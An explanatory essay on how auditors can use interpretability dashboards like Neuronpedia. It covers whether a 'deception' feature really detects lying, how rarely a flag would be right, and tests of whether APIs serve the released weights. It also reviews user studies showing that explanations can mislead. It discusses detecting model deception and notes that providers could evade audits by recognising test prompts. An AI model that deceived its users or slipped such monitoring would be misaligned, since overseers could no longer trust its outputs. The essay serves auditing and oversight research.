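Even successful steering would not show that Gemma uses its "deception" feature to deceive. Amplifying the feature strongly enough might make the model write about deceit even if its ordinary lies have a different cause. A better test would be to collect replies in which Gemma does deceive, turn the feature down, and compare the effect with that of turning down an unrelated feature that is equally active. Visitors to Neuronpedia can try a rough version of this with its steering tool. A negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one, because suppressing a behaviour often requires turning down several features at once.

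An SAE may miss part of what the model uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the real activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. SAEs have improved since then, but headline figures for variance captured can still make them look more faithful than they are.

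Attribution graphs are harder to validate because every arrow is a claim about what the model uses in its computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and these were specialists with full access to the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. An auditor who generates ten graphs on Neuronpedia and finds two that they can interpret clearly should report the other eight as well.

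Tools that describe activations in English raise the same questions in a less obvious form. Hugging Face's *J-Space* suggests asking whether a supposed internal concept plays a causal role and whether the model uses the same representation in different contexts, and a fluent description doesn't answer either question. The main figure for natural language autoencoders, 60–80% of variance recovered, can't be used as an error rate, because a description with one invented sentence might still be good enough to rebuild most of the activation. An auditor would need to know how many of the statements in such descriptions are false. One way to measure that is to plant known facts in prompts, hide them from the scorers, and count the false statements. The journalist would need that count before quoting anything from the "Detect Deception" demonstration.

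### The case for reading neurons instead

Researchers developed SAEs because they had largely given up on reading a model's own neurons. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to unrelated things. A well-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts than neurons and so packs several into each one, leaving researchers to separate them.

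In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons which seem to mix unrelated jobs have mostly been misread. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main job when positive and negative activations were counted separately. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures had developed in small steps. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing".

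A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A judge model given a description of a neuron predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. But the test compared activating passages with random text, which is easier to tell apart than the near-misses in AxBench.

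Anthropic has published some support for the same view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to have no consistent role if you read only the passages that activate it, and its automatic description does not mention John. This is a good reason to read the list of promoted words on a dashboard page as carefully as the label.

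The critics mostly question how far these findings extend. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the companion paper's limit on prediction error to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons, compared with 7.8% for the model in the companion paper, and about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest Gemma 3 model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability partly for strange situations outside the training data, so it matters which prompts the researchers tested. An auditor would share that worry, since misconduct may well be one of those situations.

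If the argument holds, a dashboard could do much of its work without SAEs. Neurons are part of the released weights, so they don't change with someone's choice of seed, and reading them doesn't depend on an imperfect copy. A publisher could cover every layer of a new model on the day of its release, and Goodfire has already put an atlas of neurons online. Existing SAE pages would seem a roundabout way of describing something simpler, though they would not become false. Someone would still have to choose the text, write the labels and test them.

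Even if MLP neurons have little superposition, SAEs might still be needed to untangle the residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition in the neurons but something like it in the residual stream. Many of the SAEs behind dashboards, including those in Gemma Scope, read that stream.

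### Features as leads

Defenders of SAEs can accept most of this evidence. In reply to Bushnaq in 2024, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, guessed that SAEs could still be useful. Paulo and Belrose call SAE features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, rather than a complete list of what the model uses. On this view, a feature is a hypothesis, for example that a model treats refund questions as negotiations. The researcher then tests it some other way, losing an afternoon if it is wrong.

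That is persuasive for researchers, but an auditor has to sign the conclusion. Someone with the weights can follow up a lead by training a probe or running a controlled experiment, while someone using only the dashboard has fewer options but can still run simple tests. The journalist could collect 50 false answers and 50 true ones from Gemma, type them into the test box, and count how often the "deception" feature is active in each set. Those counts would be better evidence than anything the page displays by default.

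Research on neurons supports using internal readings in this way. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully decomposing models to practical work such as monitoring for misconduct and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

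### How often a flag would be right

Even a feature that passes every test above can mislead someone who uses it to look for rare events. In a hypothetical example, suppose a feature is active on 90% of a model's deceptive replies and 2% of its honest ones, and one reply in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of a million replies, the feature would flag 900 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and 19,980 of the 999,000 honest ones. Only about 4% of the 20,880 flagged replies would be deceptive.

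This would be a good detector by current standards. On the AxBench measure it would score 0.94, level with the linear probe. The trouble is that honest replies are so much more common. If p is the share of replies that are deceptive, the share of flagged replies that are deceptive is:

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.02(1 − p))

| Deceptive replies | Flagged replies that are deceptive |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% |
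| 1 in 10 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% |

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, where this feature would look almost perfect. For an auditor to do the sum for real use, a dashboard would have to publish:

- The level of activity at which a reply counts as flagged, and how the values for single tokens combine into one result for the reply.
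- The share of deceptive replies flagged at that level.
- The share of honest replies flagged, including honest replies about lying.
- The number of replies behind both figures, where they came from, and how someone decided which were deceptive.

Gemma's page gives a rate of 0.135% of tokens. If those tokens fell at random, about 24% of 200-token replies would contain at least one. They probably cluster, which would lower the figure, but the rate alone isn't enough to calculate by how much.

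Sample size matters because a small error in the rate at which honest replies are flagged can greatly change the estimated share of flagged replies that are deceptive. If the 2% came from two flags among 100 honest replies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24% to 7%. The share of flagged replies that are deceptive could then be anywhere from about 1% to 27%.

The auditor also needs to know how common deceptive replies are, which no dashboard can show because it depends on the product and its users. The number of flags is little help in estimating this. In the example, the feature flags 2.09% of replies when one in 1,000 is deceptive and 2.00% when none are, so a slight error in the 2% false-positive rate could hide the difference. The auditor would have to read a sample of the product's real conversations, which the company usually holds.

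## Whether the released model is the one in use

Suppose an airline announces that its refund assistant runs on Gemma 3 27B. An auditor reads the Neuronpedia pages for that model and finds nothing alarming. The pages describe one fixed copy of Gemma, though, and the airline may have changed a lot between downloading the weights and launching the assistant.

### From weight file to product

Developers often publish a base version of a model, which continues whatever text it receives, and a chat version, which they have trained further to follow instructions. Neuronpedia has pages for both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One page has "Llama3.1-8B (Base)" in its header, which a visitor arriving from a search could easily miss.

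The airline would probably start from the chat version and might fine-tune it on old customer conversations. It might also compress the model by storing each weight less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run and slightly changes its answers. The airline would then write a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the customer's question), choose how much randomness to allow in the wording, and connect the model to tools such as a booking database. A filter might block some answers, and a router might send certain questions to a different model.

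Any of these steps can change what customers read while the dashboard stays the same. An auditor can allow for some of them:

| What the airline changes | What happens | Can a dashboard user allow for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base or chat version | The weights differ | Yes, if the site covers the right version |
| Fine-tuning or compression | The weights differ | Only by loading the new weights into a private copy of the site |
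| System prompt and tool results | The model receives different text | Yes, by pasting in the same text, if the airline discloses it |
| Randomness settings | The model picks different words from the same probabilities | Mostly, since the steering tool lets visitors set them |
| Limits on activations | The same weights compute something different | Only in a private copy, unless the site offers the same limit |
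| Filters | Software blocks or rewrites the answer | No |
| Routing | Another model answers | No, unless the airline names the other model and the site covers it |

Deployed models have already misbehaved for reasons outside their weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. In the same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. A dashboard of either model's features would have looked the same throughout, because system prompts and server faults don't alter the weights.

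A less familiar method is to limit a model's activations, as the Assistant Axis demo does. Its capped version of Llama 3.3 70B has the same weights as the ordinary one, but "The Assistant Axis" reports that capping leads to fewer harmful and sycophantic replies. Identical weight files therefore do not guarantee identical behaviour.

### Which models the dashboards cover

The airline may also have picked a model that no public dashboard covers. The table compares Neuronpedia's own list, after the site's August 2026 update, with some models missing from it.

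| Developer | On the list | Examples not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 2, 3 and 4, up to 31B | Gemini |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 3.6, up to 32B | Qwen 3.8 27B |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-2 Small, gpt-oss-20b, CircuitGPT-Python | gpt-oss-120b, the models behind ChatGPT |
| Allen AI | Olmo 3 7B and 32B | |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash | V4.1 Flash |
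| Anthropic | None | Claude |

Neuronpedia's list leaves out the strongest models, whose weights are private, and models that companies use only internally, which outsiders may not know exist. It also lacks some released models, because large models are expensive to host and someone has to build the tools for each new release. In October 2026, *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found 21 endpoints selling access to Qwen 3.8 27B (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider). The closest match on Neuronpedia's list was its predecessor, Qwen 3.6 27B.

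Coverage also varies a lot between the models on the list. Google's tools cover ten Gemma 3 models (a base and a chat version in each of five sizes) and have more than 64 million features in total. One set of pages that Neuronpedia added in late 2025 for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B covers seven layers. NDIF, a shared research service, lets people experiment remotely on the internals of released models that are too big for most outsiders to run, but they have to write code to use it.

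### The other Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. A model of that name ranked second on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, by the software developer Simon Willison, reported the ranking and then added a correction that the second-place model was not the one Meta had released. Meta's announcement had credited the score to "an experimental chat version", a phrase Willison had missed on first reading.

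LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version of Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the released version, which came 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (*Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said that tuning a version to top the leaderboard had been "relatively easy" and that the released version had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 1 May).

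An auditor could have studied every activation in the released Maverick without learning why voters liked the version on the leaderboard. The case concerned a leaderboard entry, not a product, and Meta disclosed the difference, though not prominently. Still, further tuning was enough to put two versions that most readers took to be the same model in second and 32nd place.

### Comparing an API with the weights

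Many companies sell access to released models through an API. An outsider can't see which weights are running on the company's server, but they can run the released weights and check whether the answers from those weights and from the API look like samples from the same model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to both models with the same settings, collects several answers to each, and measures how often pairs of answers agree:

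D = A_ref + A_API − 2A_between

A_ref is the average agreement between two answers from the released weights, A_API is the average agreement between two answers from the API, and A_between is the average agreement between one answer from each. Two answers agree at a position if they have the same token (or character) there.

For example, suppose the released model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the API answers "yes" 60% and "no" 40%. Two answers from the released model agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two from the API with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. So D = 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If the two models gave the same mix of answers, D would be zero on average.

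With only a few samples, D can be above zero by chance. To allow for this, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them randomly into two groups, recalculate D, and repeat perhaps 1,000 times. If the original D is larger than nearly all the shuffled values, the auditor concludes that the API's answers do not come from the reference model as the auditor ran it.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as compression and fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both Meta's full-precision weights and a common 16-bit version, and eleven failed. Some differed greatly. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B, for example, was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each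 audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no audited company saw the results before publication.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. For each prompt, the auditor generates about 100 answers with the released weights and ranks the API's answer among them by how predictable its tokens are under the released model. If the models match, every rank is equally likely. *DiFR* (2025) notes that this test compares only the overall distribution of answers. If the provider shares the random seed behind an answer, the auditor can run a stricter check by comparing that answer with the released model's token by token.

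### Endpoints that change over time

A pass applies only to the days when the auditor collected the answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities each model gave for the next token. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models with released weights. Two providers replied to questions about earlier suspected changes, but neither would give details. The method compares an endpoint with its own past, so it can't show whether the endpoint matched the released weights to begin with. It also can't show whether a change came from a new model or from new hardware and software.

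The 2026 follow-up used prompts for which a model rates two next tokens as almost equally likely, since even a tiny change in the weights can change which one ranks higher. Over 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues detected lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. In January, the company began sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. An auditor who had relied on the company's clean results from 2024 and on a dashboard for the older Mistral model would have been studying a model that no longer answered the requests.

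### What a pass or a failure leaves open

A failed test does not prove that the provider swapped the model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, kept the weights of five small models fixed and changed only the system prompt. The test by Gao and colleagues still reported a difference in 10 of 15 trials, including three in which the system prompt was a single space. The rank-based test reported one in 8 of 15.

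Providers often make such changes. Of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, 44% departed from the official format for conversations, and some added hidden instructions. Some of the 11 Llama endpoints that failed in 2024 may therefore have been running Meta's weights with extra text in the prompt. That would still matter to a customer, but it would not mean the provider had swapped the model.

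Wang and colleagues tried to get around this by testing which tool a model picks when several would work equally well. Their test told apart all 630 pairs of different models and raised one false alarm in the 15 system-prompt trials. It accepted seven of nine commercial endpoints as genuine, whereas the test by Gao and colleagues accepted one, and nobody outside the providers knows which result was closer to the truth.

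Mei and colleagues instead calibrated their test on the range of settings that an honest provider might use. It rarely raised false alarms on 26 apparently honest endpoints and usually detected when a tenth of the answers came from another model. But in one setting it almost never detected Qwen 3.6 27B being substituted for Qwen 3.8 27B, and those are the two versions that an auditor using Neuronpedia most needs to tell apart.

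Passing the test is also limited evidence that the released model is the one in use. The original test struggled to distinguish 16-bit weights from full-precision ones. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that this test usually missed compression in smaller models, and that classifiers trained to spot compressed models from their text did no better than guessing. Fine-tuning that updates all the weights is easier to detect. Gao and colleagues trained a model on computer code and could detect the change from its continuations of Wikipedia passages. LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that an airline on a budget might well choose, was harder to detect with every method that Chauvin and colleagues (2025) tried.

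A dishonest provider could also recognise the auditor's prompts and use the genuine model only for those. Cai and colleagues suggest trusted hardware as a remedy. These chips have a protected area that can certify which model is running, but the provider has to install them.

Even a perfect test would need a reference to compare against, and for closed models the best one available is usually the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used official APIs to check 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. This kind of comparison can catch a reseller serving a different model, but it can't show that the developer is serving the model it described to a regulator.

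Products are harder to test than APIs. The refund assistant's customers type into a chat window that sits in front of a system prompt, a booking database and perhaps a filter. The auditor can't reproduce those conditions with the bare weights, so the two sets of answers would almost certainly differ, and the difference would reveal little about the model. The airline would have to disclose the prompt and settings, or let the auditor send requests directly to the model.

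### When the auditor has the same file

These difficulties mostly disappear if the operator runs the released weights unmodified and is willing to show it. Suppose a city council uses the chat version of Gemma 3 27B on its own servers to answer questions about housing benefit. The auditor can download the same file from Google and compare checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents. If they match, the auditor has confirmed which weights are deployed, as some audit proposals would require, and can study the same model that residents use. Outsiders can rarely do this with a closed model, even when the developer cooperates.

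Most of what remains is text and settings. The council could hand over its system prompt, randomness settings, filter rules and list of tools, and in many countries a journalist could request them under freedom-of-information law. The auditor could then load them into a private copy of Neuronpedia, ask the questions residents ask and watch the same model answer. SAEs and labels for Gemma 3 27B are already published, so nobody would need to make new ones.

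The council would have to let someone compute the checksum on the server itself, since checking a file on a memory stick would show little about which model is running. If the council bought the assistant from a supplier that had fine-tuned Gemma, the checksum would not match the released model's, and the auditor would need the supplier's weights.

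## How people read explanation tools, according to user studies

Even if the council's auditor has the right model and a feature with an accurate label, someone still has to interpret the dashboard and decide what it means for the people asking about housing benefit. Researchers have studied how data scientists, students and members of the public interpret various explanation tools, and some of those studies led to the concern that such tools make people too trusting.

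The studies measure trust, confidence and accuracy, which are easy to confuse. Trust is how willing people are to rely on a model or a tool. Confidence is how sure they are of their own reading. Accuracy is whether that reading is right, which researchers can judge only if they have an answer to compare it with. An auditor could trust the council's assistant and feel sure they understood the dashboard, but still have misread it. A rise in trust isn't bad in itself, since people should trust a good model more after examining it closely. Over-trust means relying on a tool more than its accuracy warrants, so researchers need to measure accuracy as well as trust to show it.

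### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested two tools that data scientists use to understand models trained on tables of data. One fits a generalized additive model, which scores each input separately and adds the scores, so a chart can show exactly how the prediction changes with, say, age. The other, SHAP, works on more complex models and divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

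The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, such as missing values and duplicate categories. They then planted these problems in 1994 US census data and trained models on it to predict who earned more than $50,000. For one problem, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average in the data, so the charts showed a spike in predicted income at that age. They gave each of 11 data scientists one of the two tools and a set of questions.

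Only four of the 11 voiced suspicion about the spike, and only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category. On average, participants caught 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike that the explanation "clearly shows it... makes sense". Another was unsure about SHAP but reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". A newcomer to Neuronpedia, which is public and has well-known funders, might easily reason the same way.

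Kaur and colleagues interpret this behavior as over-trust, but participants' scores for the tools on a standard trust questionnaire barely changed during the session. The stronger evidence is the gap between participants' confidence and the number of problems they found.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw the real charts. The others saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. The altered charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but made no significant difference to how ready they thought it was for deployment. About two thirds of all participants rated its readiness favourably.

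Kaur and colleagues asked participants what the score on an axis of each type of chart meant. Depending on the chart, 2–6% explained it accurately, and about half had no real understanding of it. The equivalent on a Neuronpedia page is the activation value beside each passage, which has no natural unit and whose size depends on how the SAE was built.

Some of the survey's results are reassuring. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Participants who felt they understood the charts tended to answer more of the factual questions correctly (a correlation of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match). People using the additive model made fewer mistakes than people using SHAP.

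### An explanation that matches the model and still misleads

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) studied explanations that would mislead even an attentive reader. They recruited 47 law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, whom the paper calls "domain experts", and showed them 37 facts that a model might use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students most often said the model should ignore race and gender, and they most wanted it to consider earlier time in jail and missed court dates.

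The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the other two. They wrote three simplified explanations of it, each matching the model's predictions in at least 97% of cases. In the main study, 41 of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
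|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation using race, gender, jail time and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation using none of the four | 70% |
| An explanation using jail time and missed court dates only | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages could easily have been different, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The effect appeared even though the researchers had told everyone that the explanations showed correlations and not causes.

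The trick works because a model's inputs overlap. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the point with a model that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal. The model and the explanation follow different rules:

model: answer 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

explanation: answer 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

The two rules agree in every case, so the explanation scores 100% for fidelity even though it names the wrong input. If x₂ were race and x₁ were a harmless variable correlated with it, a judge relying on the explanation would not learn that the model used race. Someone would have to change x₂ while holding x₁ fixed to find the error, because comparing more predictions on the same kind of data would not reveal it.

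These findings matter for dashboards mainly because a dashboard can leave out relevant features. Goodfire removed many harmful features from its public demo for sensible reasons, and an SAE can fail to learn a feature at all. A regulator who searched such a site for "race", found nothing and felt reassured would be in much the same position as the law students in the bottom row.

Letting people ask questions may help. The six students left over from the main study could explore the bail model interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result is a reason to value the parts of Neuronpedia where visitors can enter their own text.

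### Reading more than the explanation contains

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) studied 200 members of the British public, using accurate explanations of simple models that predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease. Of the participants, 79% had little or no knowledge of machine learning.

Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement. The other sounded relevant but could not be judged from the explanation, so its right answer was always "cannot infer".

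| Explanation | What it shows | What people might wrongly read into it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | How much each input matters to the model overall | How an input affects a particular prediction |
| Decision surface | How one person's prediction changes as two inputs vary | That those two inputs matter most |
| Counterfactual | A change of inputs that would alter one person's result | That the inputs in the example matter most |
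| Model architecture | The model's structure | The combined effect of several inputs |

For instance, a bar chart might rank inputs by importance, with glucose first. It does not show whether higher insulin would raise or lower someone's predicted risk, because the bars show only how much each input matters.

Participants understood the first two kinds of explanation best, but they also over-read them most. When an explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly. When it didn't, participants who correctly answered "cannot infer" were less confident than those who had misread the explanation.

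This fits the survey of data scientists better than it first appears. Kaur and colleagues found that confidence went with accuracy on questions whose answers were in the charts, such as which input ranked third, and Xuan and colleagues found the same. Confidence became misleading when people had to judge what the explanation could not show, which most of the hard questions in an audit require.

The journalist could apply the same exercise to Gemma's "deception, lying, dishonesty" page. The statement "The feature makes the word 'lying' more likely" is true, and the page shows it. The right answer for both "The feature is active when Gemma lies to users" and "Gemma lies more than other models" is "cannot infer". Nobody in this study saw a feature page, but a three-word label is about as easy to understand as explanations get. If the pattern holds, labels and tools that turn activations into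 English sentences are at particular risk of being misread.

### Experts who use the tool too little

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP to explore a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Participants thought aloud as they worked, then answered ten questions about the model and its explanations.

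The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%. With so few people, the gap could well be chance, but there is no sign that expertise helped. Both groups were highly confident, with the novices averaging 5.95 out of 7 and the experts 6.1.

How participants used the charts is more informative than their scores. Novices studied the SHAP charts closely, returned to them before answering, and treated them as the truth about the model. Experts started with their own ideas, examined one chart of each kind and skimmed the rest, and often preferred to write their own code. Several experts blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly identified where the oddities came from.

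An expert auditor could easily dismiss a real problem shown on a dashboard as an artefact. SAEs do produce unstable features and bad labels, so this is a reasonable first reaction to a strange reading, as well as a convenient one. The expert still needs to check the reading some other way, as does a novice who believes everything the dashboard shows.

Naqvi and colleagues first recruited 400 people who scored high on a test of AI knowledge, but in interviews most turned out not to know the subject, and they were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded that round and recruited through universities and professional networks instead. Nobody in the study was over 30, so even the final "experts" may differ from auditors with decades of practice.

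### Showing people a chatbot's traits

The tools discussed so far explain models that work on tables of data. There is much less research on how people interpret the internals of a language model, but two studies from the MIT Media Lab come close to testing a dashboard in everyday use.

In the first study, *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot that ran on a small Llama model. Of these participants, 42 also saw a circular chart that predicted how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. The researchers calculated the predictions by projecting the model's activations onto a direction for each trait. Everyone then chatted with their chatbot for up to ten minutes.

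People who saw the chart rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again. After the chat, they reported more trust in their chatbot than the comparison group did (5.60 against 5.13). But they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, they revised their instructions no more often, and their final chatbots had similar trait readings to the comparison group's.

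It is uncertain whether the chart raised trust, although it appeared to do so without any benefit. The group with the chart already reported somewhat more trust before seeing it, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The chart may have made people more trusting, or more trusting people may have landed in that group by chance.

The readings were more reliable for some traits than for others. To check them, the researchers had a language model write instructions that called for each trait at five strengths, then measured R², the share of the variation in the readings that the requested strength accounts for. R² was as high as 0.90 for some traits, but only about 0.56 for sycophancy and 0.34 for hallucination. An auditor would particularly care about those last two traits, but the chart displayed them in the same way as the others.

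The follow-up, described in Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, was larger and more careful. It recruited 246 people and used a bigger model, Llama 3.1 8B, with six traits. Each participant had two ten-minute conversations, one with a helpful assistant and one with a bold role-playing character. Nobody saw any readings in the first conversation. In the second, the researchers split participants at random into three groups:

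- 81 saw only a list of the traits and their definitions.
- 85 saw a fixed chart, calculated from the chatbot's instructions before the conversation began.
- 80 saw a chart that updated after every message, with a history of each trait and an alert for the largest change.

Before and after each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on every trait from −10 to +10, for example from sycophantic to honest. The researchers measured how far these ratings were from the readings.

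In the first conversation, without a chart, people's ratings were further from the readings after ten minutes than before they started. In the second, people with either kind of chart came closer to the readings than people without one, by 0.36 standard deviations. If the errors in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, someone with a chart would be more accurate than someone without one about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. People with the updating chart did better than people with the fixed one by a similar margin, and the benefit was concentrated in conversations with the role-playing character, whose readings changed more.

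The study is also the best evidence that a display can limit overconfidence. People who never saw a chart rated their ability to predict the model 0.41 points higher at the end of the study than at the start, on a seven-point scale, although they had become no more accurate. Their trust in the model also rose, by 0.27 points. Neither measure rose among people who had seen a chart.

That is the opposite of what the 2025 result would suggest, since trust rose in the group without the display. But the rise in self-rated ability barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), and Karny and colleagues report no direct comparison of the changes between groups. One group's rise can be significant and another's not, even when the two changes are similar. The claim that the chart tempered overconfidence is therefore plausible, but a study still needs to test the difference directly.

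### What "calibration" measured

The 2026 study describes its main result as better calibration. In weather forecasting, calibration is about outcomes, so a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Here it means that a person's ratings were close to the tool's readings. With both on a scale from −1 to 1, the error for one participant is:

error = √[((r₁ − s₁)² + (r₂ − s₂)² + … + (r₆ − s₆)²) / 6]

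Each r is the participant's rating of a trait, and each s is the tool's average reading for that trait over the conversation. Squaring makes large misses count for more. A participant who is off by 0.3 on all six traits has an error of 0.3. If one of those misses were 1.38 instead, the error would be about 0.63.

The figure of 1.38 comes from participant P224, who asked the role-playing chatbot for advice about making friends and getting into audiobook narration. P224 looked at the updating chart but decided to judge the chatbot by its replies, found them "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible empathy rating, +1. The tool's average empathy reading was −0.38. The researchers present this as a case of someone who ignored the display and got the answer wrong.

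But P224's answer was wrong only if the tool's reading was correct. If a bug had reversed the sign of the empathy reading, participants who followed the chart would have scored well for calling a warm chatbot cold, and P224 would have scored badly for noticing that it was warm. The result therefore shows that people learned to read the chart. Karny and colleagues point out that participants couldn't simply copy a number from the screen, because they had to form a view of the whole conversation. That is a fair point about the task's difficulty, but it doesn't make the readings more accurate.

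The wording of the task makes the improvement harder to interpret. Participants had to rate the "activation level" of each trait, which people without a chart could not see. They presumably rated how the chatbot came across, while people with a chart may have reported what the chart showed. Some of the improvement could have come from understanding the question better.

The researchers tested the gauge's accuracy in a separate validation. For each trait, they had Claude write ten sets of instructions at each of ten strengths, from the trait's complete opposite to its maximum. They ran the model on 20 questions with each set and compared the gauge's readings with the requested strengths. R² was at least 0.90 for all six traits, a clear improvement on the 2025 version.

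The researchers also checked the instructions. Three people, one of them an author, read 60 sets and guessed the intended strength of each. Their guesses were off by about one point on average on the ten-point scale, so Claude had mostly written what the researchers asked for.

This is good evidence that the readings follow how strongly the instructions demand a trait. It is weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, because the human raters judged the instructions rather than the chatbot's replies to real users. The researchers also chose the layer with the best R² on this test, which probably inflates the result slightly.

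Another test used messages Claude had written to provoke each trait. With the assistant, messages designed to bring out empathy raised the empathy reading by 0.66 on average, on a scale where 1 is about the strongest expression the researchers had managed to produce. Messages designed to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy reading by only 0.06, a change that someone watching the chart would barely have seen. Either the messages failed to make the model sycophantic, or they succeeded and the reading barely reflected it.

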